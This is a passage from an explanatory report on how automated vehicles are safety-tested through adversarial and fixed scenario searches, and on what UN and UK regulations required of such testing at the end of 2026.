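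The proof doesn't cover adversaries that react to the tested vehicle, because these can lead different systems into different situations. Weng and colleagues warn against using the share of failed runs to measure how aggressive such an adversary is, because a robot that passes the supposedly harsher test may still fail the milder one. They propose estimating the set of situations in which a system is probably safe against a given adversary, and comparing those sets.

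A fixed list of scenarios is the simplest alternative. Kusano and colleagues chose one partly because results from adaptive searches are hard to compare between software releases. Results from their fixed list still needed interpretation. In one group of pedestrian scenarios, a new release collided more often than the old one because it braked early instead of driving closely past the pedestrian. This change in behavior also altered when the reference driver began to react, so the comparison with that driver barely changed.

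The list is fairer if it pools the failures from equal searches against each system, and both systems are then run on every scenario in it. It should not come from a search against only one of the systems, since that system would fail every scenario on it.

Liu and colleagues' framework includes a competency test that draws scenarios from a fixed range. For cut-ins, it sorts cases by the braking they need, leaves out the trivial and infeasible ones, and requires the system to avoid a collision in all the rest. The certificate depends on the assumption that a system that passes one case will also pass similar ones. The test could also miss B's tracking fault, because avoiding a collision at 45 m takes braking of only 0.7 m/s², so the cut-in might be classed as trivial and never run. Liu and colleagues themselves cite a finding that over 90% of automated vehicle crashes happened without unusual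 road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand.

With importance sampling, the adversary can adapt and results from different searches can still be compared. The weights convert each search's crashes into an estimate of the crash rate in ordinary traffic, and these estimates are comparable as long as the searches use the same traffic model and each estimate comes with an interval.

### What regulators ask for at the end of 2026

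None of the main rules prescribes a search objective, but they differ in the kind of result they require.

| Rule | Position at the end of 2026 | Result required |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157, lane-keeping on motorways | adopted in 2021 | attribution by avoidability, then a verdict |
| UN Regulation 185, automated driving in general | within the period for objections | an argument that may combine all three, with a cause for each test collision under proposed guidance |
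| Global Technical Regulation 26, its counterpart | each country decides whether to apply it | as for Regulation 185 |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | law, with a general safety standard | a comparison with careful and competent drivers |

Regulation 157 is the most specific. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* explains that the automated system is expected to avoid any accident that the regulation's driver models class as preventable. A distance or time-to-collision (TTC) score can help a developer find hard cases, but it can't show compliance.

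The newer rules cover systems that do all the driving. The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted them on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), but Regulation 185 is not yet in force. A United Nations notice (2026) dated 30 July gives participating countries six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. Each country uses its own process to adopt all or part of the global version, according to the US road safety agency NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026).

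UN News (2026) reports that an automated system must match or exceed a competent human driver's performance. The manufacturer must demonstrate this in a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured argument backed by evidence. In session reports collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group says the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring on the road than on strict test methods and pass-fail criteria.

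The drafters have also discussed guidance on the human comparison. One proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, treats the competent and careful driver as a general concept. Manufacturers would explain how they apply it, and no approach would count as better than another. A reference-driver test like Waymo's would be one option.

Another proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation*, would stop listing a collision as an example of failing the requirements, because other people cause some collisions and some are unavoidable. A separate proposal, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), would require a root-cause analysis of any collision during the manufacturer's real-world tests or the confirmatory tests. If the automated system contributed, the manufacturer would have to show before approval that it had dealt with the cause. This kind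 of attribution is broader than blame, since a slow reaction can contribute to a crash that another driver started.

Safety metrics have a clearer role after approval. A European Commission presentation from October 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), reported a test of possible warning signs on recorded human driving that included 1,402 crashes. When a crash was paired with a stretch of normal driving, the two could be told apart 88% of the time by the distance to the vehicle ahead and 83% of the time by TTC. Those figures support using either metric to monitor a fleet, where no search is selecting scenarios for low values.

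Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, criticised the flexibility of the new rules. It told the road safety agency that comparing a system with a hypothetical human driver is insufficient without objective measurement criteria. It also asked for the miles driven alongside reported crashes, because a crash count alone can't show how safe a system is.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 says that the government's safety principles must aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers, but it similarly leaves open how to measure this. A manufacturer could use a crash rate or compare responses to individual conflicts, and the two methods can give different results. A system that reacts faster than a careful driver in every conflict, but gets into twice as many, may pass the comparison of responses and fail on crash rate.
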